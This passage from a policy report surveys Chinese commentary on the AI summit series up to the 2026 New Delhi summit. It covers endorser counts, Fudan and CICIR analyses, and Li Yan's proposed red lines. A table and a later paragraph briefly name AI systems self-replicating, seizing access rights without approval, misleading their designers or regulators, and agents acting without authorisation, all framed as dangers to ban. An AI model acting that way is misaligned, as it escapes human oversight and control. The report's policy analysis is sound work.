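Published counts of the Declaration's endorsers differ because the number kept rising. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's state broadcaster, reported 88 countries and international organisations on 21 February. Two days later, MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) reported 89. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 91 as of 25 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among those that joined late.

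The Indian foreign ministry's website lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. China is on the list, and GDN Online had already named it as an endorser when the total was 86 countries and two organisations.

After Bletchley, Zeng Yi wanted a meeting of at least 40 countries, though he had a stronger preference for the UN. The New Delhi summit easily passed 40 countries, but it was not a UN meeting.

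The number of endorsers also makes it hard to call the summit a "small circle". Russia, Iran and Cuba endorsed the Declaration along with the United States and its allies. But so many countries can agree more easily on a text that commits them to little, and this one left out both the UN role that China wanted and the severe risks that had prompted the first summit.

### Vindication, competition or little weight

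The available comments give some support to two Chinese views of New Delhi: that it proved the summits had adopted China's agenda, and that it was an attempt by India to take China's place among developing countries. They don't give the same support to a third possible view, that the summit was a minor event. Most of the comments are more about India or the Global South than about the Declaration.

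Of the Chinese responses, a March 2026 podcast that Tsinghua's Xiao Qian hosted with Jiang Tianjiao, a scholar of AI governance at Fudan, came closest to presenting the summit as vindication. CISS's *The Global South's Voice in AI Governance* (2026) introduces the summit as the first in the Global South, held at a time of "technological monopolies and the digital divide". Li Qiang had raised the same themes in Shanghai. The introduction also describes the summit as bringing a "new landscape" of AI cooperation and governance, and raises the question of what role China has played in that cooperation.

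Xiao reviewed Gao's brief on a Western bloc in 2024. Sixteen months later she hosted a discussion of an AI summit as a place where developing countries could be heard. The subject and the host country had both changed, so this is only mild evidence that her own view of the summits had changed.

The introduction also contains a doubt about how countries can pursue sovereign AI, meaning AI under their own national control, without slipping into technological protectionism. India was one of the countries pursuing sovereign AI. The issue matters to China because governments that insist on home-grown models have less reason to use Chinese ones. The introductions do not give Jiang's answer.

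*The Global South's Voice in AI Governance* (2026), a notice of the same podcast from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovation Governance, calls New Delhi the first international AI summit "ever hosted in the Global South". Fudan could have claimed that first for its own city, Shanghai, because China regards itself as a developing country and had held intergovernmental meetings on AI there in 2024 and 2025.

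Even after a developing country hosted the summit, Jiang still objected to Western countries' control of the rules, at least in AI governance generally. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues (2026) published *全球南方视角下的大金砖人工智能合作* ("AI cooperation in the greater BRICS from the perspective of the Global South"), a report on AI cooperation among the enlarged BRICS group. One heading describes escaping developed countries' technological constraints and "monopoly on rules" (规则垄断, translation) as a "security need" for such cooperation.

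Zhu Rongsheng's comments before the summit come closest to describing India as a competitor, though he did not use that word. He said India was trying to move into the core of AI governance and gain influence from the rivalry between Beijing and Washington, but he did not object to this. Lin Minwang looked for areas where China and India could work together. Neither said that India was taking a role that belonged to China.

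Later articles in *Global Times* kept the same mixture of rivalry and possible partnership. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), published in September after a BRICS summit in New Delhi, reported that Chinese analysts saw common interests in AI applications, open-source technology and digital infrastructure, but thought the two countries needed more political trust to make use of them. The article responded to a Chinese proposal at the BRICS summit, so it is evidence of how Chinese analysts saw India as a partner, not of how they judged the AI summit.

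In December the newspaper published *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* (Lan, 2026) with a photograph of the February summit. Lan Jianxue called India's new family of home-grown models a milestone, but argued that the traditional business of the country's IT industry might not survive AI. He cited falling employment in the sector and a shift in profits from large workforces to computing power and products. His view of India is closer to Lin's second or third tier than to Mathur's rising power, though he was judging India's economy, not its diplomacy.

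At the summit exhibition, an Indian university presented a robot dog as its own until internet users recognised it as a model that the Chinese company Unitree sells from $1,600. The Hong Kong news site Sing Tao Headline reported the story as a scandal and quoted India's main opposition party, which said the government had made the country a laughing stock in AI. The ridicule it reported came from Indians, and the site is not a mainland state outlet, so the report is weak evidence of official Chinese opinion.

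Research for this report found no named Chinese commentator who dismissed the summit as unimportant. The best evidence that anyone in China held this view is indirect. The Fudan centre's report on the Action Plan says that a new phase of AI governance, in which principles give way to institutions and projects, began with the plan's publication in Shanghai. It therefore treats a Chinese document, rather than a summit, as the turning point.

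## From New Delhi to December 2026: where Chinese writers now place the summits

Two surveys of world AI governance, both published at Fudan University in mid-2026, are the best guide to how Chinese researchers ranked the summits after New Delhi. Anyone writing a survey has to choose which meetings to include and what to put them beside, so even a brief mention gives some idea of a summit's standing.

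One survey is the first issue of a journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), a Fudan centre that the Shanghai city government supports. The issue includes articles by researchers at CICIR, SIIS and CASS, the three state institutes missing from the Chinese commentary on the Paris summit. The other survey is the centre's July report on governance trends, by Yao and colleagues, published in Chinese and English.

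### The summits as Western policy

Yao and colleagues discuss the summits in a subsection on national policies. They first describe what China has done for international cooperation, including the 2025 Action Plan and an initiative on open-source AI. They think safety has since faded as a subject at "the US and Western level" (美西方层面, translation). Their evidence is that the Paris and New Delhi summits moved towards development, innovation and investment, that Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes, and that the G7 issued a statement on AI and prosperity in June 2025.

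The English edition, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), sharpens the contrast with China by introducing the Western policies with "By contrast", which has no equivalent in the Chinese text.

Counting the New Delhi summit as Western is odd, because in the previous paragraph the authors include India among the Global South countries that are building AI under national control. In March their centre had also advertised the summit as the first AI summit in the Global South. They may mean that the series belongs to the West because Western governments started it, but they do not explain.

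The New Delhi Declaration deserves the criticism about safety, but the criticism applies to China too. China endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts, and the official summaries of its speeches at both summits did not mention dangerous models. Elsewhere in their report, Yao and colleagues welcome the growing attention to capacity building and access. They count this as progress when China promotes it, though they treat much the same change of emphasis at a summit as neglect.

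Yao and colleagues object that Western governments have stopped talking about safety. This is nearly the reverse of a common complaint from 2023. Before Bletchley, the SIIS researchers suspected Britain of using a safety summit to secure its own leadership in technology.

Yao and colleagues do not mention the summits in the next subsection, on international organisations. They describe the UN as the "main channel", with a 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that first met in Geneva in July 2026. They place three other groups around it: the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian group that China helped found. More governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration than belong to those three groups combined, so low participation cannot explain the omission.

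This classification is not necessarily hostile. In 2024, 15 Chinese institutions that surveyed the field also put Bletchley under national policies, along with China's own Shanghai conference. Yao and colleagues do the same with the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. They seem to regard a platform that one government launches as part of its foreign policy.

### Rules that travel with products

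Yao and colleagues pay little attention to summits of any kind when they discuss who writes the rules. They think China and the United States are both trying to gain a "first-mover institutional advantage" (先发制度优势, translation) by settling their own tests, compliance templates and risk categories at home, then promoting them abroad and drawing other countries into their technical ecosystems. A country that joins one adopts its interfaces and data rules, and later finds it hard to leave.

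This is more candid than most Chinese writing on the subject, because it attributes the same ambition to China. It also weakens the view of the summits as a place to set rules. If rules spread mainly through the systems that countries buy, voluntary summit declarations matter much less than those purchases.

State media also connected influence over governance with technical strength. In the *Global Times* feature *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) presented domestic strength as the foundation of China's role in governance. They began with what China had built at home, and their first example was Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone could download.

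The Fudan report also uses the phrase "small circle", but Yao and colleagues apply it to American cooperation with allies on chips, supply chains and military technology. The Chinese edition makes this point twice in different words. In one version, the allies are imposing a "blockade" (封锁) and hardening a "de-Sinicised" small circle (translations). The other has "management" (管理) instead of "blockade" and "autonomous" instead of "de-Sinicised". It is apparently a softened revision of the first, which was left in by mistake. Neither version includes the AI summits in the circle.

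### Li Yan's case for red lines

Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute of science, technology and cyber security, treats the summits more favourably in the Fudan journal. Li Yan lists the UN first, as the most representative and authoritative platform, then groups such as the G7, G20 and BRICS, and then the British, South Korean, French and Indian summits, as attempts to build "new international platforms" for AI governance. The same paragraph mentions China's World AI Conference. Li Yan does not complain about who hosted the summits or who was invited.

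The later criticism concerns results. Li Yan writes that several high-level AI summits have exposed sharp differences between countries and mostly produced voluntary guidelines and declarations. Li attributes this to conflicting interests. Governments need to coordinate because AI risks cross borders, but developed countries want markets and leadership in standards, while developing countries want technology and fair treatment.

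This explanation is more convincing than a Fudan professor's accusation of "hegemony" after Paris, because it can account for New Delhi, where a developing country hosted and the text was still voluntary. But it also applies to the forums that China prefers. The Action Plan published in Shanghai is not binding. Yao and colleagues point out that more than ten years of UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding agreement, partly because decisions need consensus and a few states can block them. China's 2023 Initiative asked for decisions on AI governance to be made by consensus too.

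For the gravest risks, Li Yan thinks voluntary promises are no longer enough. The article proposes two levels of control:

- A **yellow line** would apply when a model showed abnormal capabilities or began to exceed its limits. Its developer would face a full assessment, closer monitoring and restrictions on use.
- A **red line** would apply when there was a credible path to mass casualties, the collapse of society, the paralysis of critical infrastructure or a threat to human existence. Research and deployment would stop immediately, and a third party would investigate.

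Li Yan also lists uses and behaviours to ban outright. Several resemble the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024.

| Danger | The scientists' red lines, 2024 | Li Yan's proposed bans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | No copying or self-improvement without explicit human approval and help | No self-replication or self-iteration without human approval |
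| Gaining power | No undue increase in a system's own power and influence | No system may give itself greater access rights across other systems without human approval |
| Weapons | No substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction | No use of AI to design or spread dangerous biological agents or technology for weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattacks | No autonomous attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm | No autonomous, large-scale destructive attacks |
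| Deception | No consistent misleading of designers or regulators | No use of AI for large-scale political deception, forged identities or manipulation of opinion |

The two lists differ most on deception. The scientists were worried about models that mislead their testers, while Li Yan is worried about people who use AI to mislead the public. Chinese regulators already focus heavily on controlling public opinion, so Li Yan's proposed ban on such deception would fit existing policy more easily. Li Yan also wants to prohibit lethal autonomous attacks without human supervision.

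The article matters because its author, who now calls for a mandatory halt to dangerous research, is a director at an institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security. That does not make the proposal government policy, but it weakens the objection that only a few people at Tsinghua care about frontier risk.

The proposal's biggest gap is enforcement, since Li Yan does not name a body that would test the models, decide whether one had crossed a red line or order its developer to stop. The proposal also fits poorly with the article's advice to lower expectations and begin with easier problems, because rival governments would find few things harder to accept than a compulsory stop to research.

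### What the summits left behind

Li Yan wants the red lines to build on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit, but does not mention the summit. Yao and colleagues similarly call the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* a landmark of continuing work among scientists, without mentioning that governments commissioned it at Bletchley.

Both texts therefore rely on summit products when they discuss dangerous models. The early summits seem to have influenced Chinese thinking on frontier risk more than their low place in these surveys suggests. Both products come from the meetings that dealt most directly with safety, and neither text uses anything comparable from Paris or New Delhi.

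### A "core circle" with China in it

Li Yan wants small groups of countries to begin the work that large groups cannot. Countries that already agree on many issues would form a "core governance circle", share information, align their standards, test models together and prepare for emergencies. Others would join once they saw results. Yao and colleagues also recommend a core governance circle (核心治理圈), built up from pilot projects in particular fields.

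This closely resembles the core circle that Gao Longxu warned about in 2024 and the small-group rule-making that the SIIS researchers criticised in 2023.

Li Yan's new circle is meant to grow, with the UN keeping its leading role, but the safety institutes' network also admitted new members. Li Yan does not name the founding countries. If China is one of them, the circle would differ from Gao's bloc mainly in its membership. That suggests that much of the Chinese objection to the network was about being excluded, and that an invitation might have resolved it.

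Yao and colleagues propose "interface-type cooperation" (接口型合作, translation) as another way to limit bloc formation. Rival countries would agree on model interfaces, data formats and testing tools so that their systems could still work together, even if the countries could not agree on common rules. This would require less of governments than a core circle, but a shared testing tool would not settle which test results should stop a model's release.

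### A survey without the summits

Feng Shuai of SIIS and Zhang Tianyu, a master's student there, do not mention the summits in their article on international organisations in the same journal. Feng is secretary-general of the SIIS research centre that Lu Chuanying headed when leading the 2023 report on AI rules.

Feng and Zhang divide the field into the UN system, groups of states such as the G7, G20 and OECD, and technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. They acknowledge that the G7 and G20 have no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, but include them because they matter in practice. They also include the World Economic Forum, which is not an intergovernmental body. The summits' informality therefore does little to explain why Feng and Zhang leave them out.

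A better reason to leave out the summits is that they have no fixed membership. Each host draws up its own guest list, and different countries endorse each text, whereas the G7 has the same members every year and can return to unfinished work. But Feng and Zhang do not make this argument, and they also leave out the World AI Conference and the World AI Cooperation Organization, so they probably did not mean to slight the summits.

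Feng and Zhang credit the G7 with the first self-regulatory framework for frontier models. The G7 published its guiding principles and code of conduct for developers on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. China has never belonged to the G7, yet they praise its efficiency and do not call it a "small circle".

Feng and Zhang's main argument about forums is that neutrality makes them work. In their view, governments and companies that distrust one another will talk if they trust the organiser, and both the UN and the World Economic Forum have that trust. By this standard, a summit called by London or New Delhi, or a conference called by Beijing, is at a disadvantage because the host has interests of its own.

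Feng and Zhang's argument is not well supported. They give no evidence of how governments see either organisation, and many of their claims about success rely on the organisations' own publications. The G7 also counts against their argument, since they consider it effective although nobody would call it neutral.

### The summits seen through Western think tanks

Lang Ping, who directs security studies at CASS's Institute of World Economics and Politics, and the doctoral student Zhang Mengxi collected 911 AI publications by seven Western think tanks, dated from January 2023 to April 2026, and sorted them into five groups by theme. The smallest group, international cooperation and global governance, had 94 publications, or about 10 per cent. National strategy and great-power competition had 247.

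These figures are weak evidence of how much the summits matter. Six of the seven think tanks are American and one is Belgian, so none are from the countries that hosted the summits. The researchers also gave each publication only one theme, so they could have put an article on a summit under military risk or competition.

In their discussion of global governance, Lang and Zhang mention that Western researchers have followed the AI safety summits. They cite a 2024 Brookings article whose title describes the Bletchley process as a possible building block for cooperation on safety, but they do not discuss its argument. They say more about an April 2026 Carnegie publication on the New Delhi summit. In their summary, the United States opposed all multilateral initiatives on AI governance there, which showed that the leading AI countries had little reason to create a global oversight body.

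That summary goes too far, because the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. A more defensible claim is that the declaration was entirely voluntary, so Washington's endorsement is no sign that it would accept oversight.

Lang and Zhang expect AI relations between China and the West to involve tighter controls on advanced chips and models, competition to supply the Global South, and limited room for talks on model testing, catastrophic risk and nuclear stability. They do not name a summit or the UN as the venue for these talks. They recommend that China pursue practical cooperation with developing countries and make its rules more compatible with those of others, so that its technology and standards can spread.

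### What officials said from July to October

Chinese officials were more consistent than the scholars. On 6 July 2026 Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, spoke at the first session of the Global Dialogue. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that he asked countries to uphold the UN as the main channel and to focus on capacity building. He also said countries had the right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides".

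Jia did not name anyone, but he might have had in mind proposals that American think tanks had been making. Lang and Zhang describe these as calling for the United States to export complete AI systems to its allies and to undecided countries in the Global South. Jia's complaint is about pressure on buyers, and changing a summit's guest list or drafting could not remove that pressure.

Jia also used the UN meeting to invite everyone to the World AI Conference in Shanghai later that month. Lin Jian of the foreign ministry had made the same invitation just before the Paris summit. Such invitations are evidently routine and not a sign that China lacked interest in Paris, since Jia made his at the UN, which China ranks above every other forum.

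The fullest statement came on 21 August from Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, at a UN event in Xi'an. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026), he called the UN-centred system "irreplaceable" and praised the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel as important platforms. He also listed what China had contributed since Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative:

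- a UN resolution on capacity building
- a Chinese action plan on the same subject
- an initiative for international cooperation on using AI across the economy
- the World AI Cooperation Organization.

Sun did not mention any AI summit. He could have cited China's endorsement of three summit texts, as a ministry spokesperson had done with the Paris text, but he was speaking in front of the UN's deputy secretary-general and had good reason to concentrate on the UN.

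On 26 October spokesperson Guo Jiakun invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026), he called AI a "litmus test" for global governance and said the system could not become fairer unless the Global South grew more capable. Sun had already called AI a test of the system in August, so this was probably an agreed line. Guo was answering a reporter's question about a Chinese progress report on capacity building, so he had little reason to bring up the summits.

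Officials could explain China's whole policy on AI governance without mentioning the summits. Each of these omissions has an innocent explanation, so they do not show that Beijing has turned against the summits.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization as a measure

The new organisation is better evidence of what China values than a speech, because founding an institution takes more effort. Yao and colleagues still described it as a proposal in July 2026, but by August, Sun said that China had established it.

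Premier Li Qiang made the proposal in July 2025, only five months after the Paris summit. Better treatment in Paris had quietened the complaints about exclusion, but it had not persuaded Beijing to rely on the summits for international cooperation on AI.

Yao and colleagues describe the organisation as a key platform for the Global South, so its purpose overlaps more with New Delhi's agenda than with Bletchley's. Unlike a summit, it has members, so it can continue the work between meetings, and China does not have to wait for another host to choose the subject.

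Founding another body is hard to reconcile with the BRICS declaration that Yao and colleagues cite with approval, in which the leaders opposed fragmentation and duplication in AI governance. A new body also fits the Tsinghua forecast that governments would set up competing meetings to gain influence. Chinese officials could answer that the organisation helps to carry out the UN's resolution on capacity building. That depends on what it provides to its members, and Sun and Guo gave no details.

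China also attended the New Delhi summit and endorsed its text after proposing the organisation, so it evidently sees no need to choose between them. It can attend a summit and influence the wording while putting more effort into an institution it started.

### Where dangerous models would be discussed

Concern about frontier AI grew in China during 2026. Yao and colleagues cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. In its first month of closed testing, it found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in software and critical infrastructure, faster than people could repair them. Sun said in August that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and asked countries to work together against misuse.

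By October the concern included AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Pan Jingyu, who directs a centre for AI cooperation between China and Shanghai Cooperation Organisation countries, told Global Times (2026) at a forum in Xiong'an, near Beijing, that unauthorised actions by agents were becoming a more prominent threat. Pan also warned that AI was making cyberattacks easier to launch. He called for stronger international coordination but did not name a venue for it.

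The scholars made more specific proposals. Yao and colleagues want the UN to develop a code of conduct on AI safety, using existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. They also recommend unofficial talks between academics and think tanks. These talks can continue when relations between governments are bad, and participants can find points of agreement before officials negotiate. Li Yan prefers to start with technical cooperation between two or a few countries. In September Xiao Qian of Tsinghua supported a new government dialogue between China and the United States.

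Under these proposals, the UN would set the general rules and smaller groups would do much of the early work on frontier risk. A few countries can discuss a dangerous model in more detail than 90 can, and most of the leading developers are in China and the United States. But countries left out of the talks would have to accept whatever the two powers agreed, a complaint Chinese diplomats have long made about Western clubs.

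A summit could still host such talks, as a side event in New Delhi did. None of the four proposals gives the summits that role.
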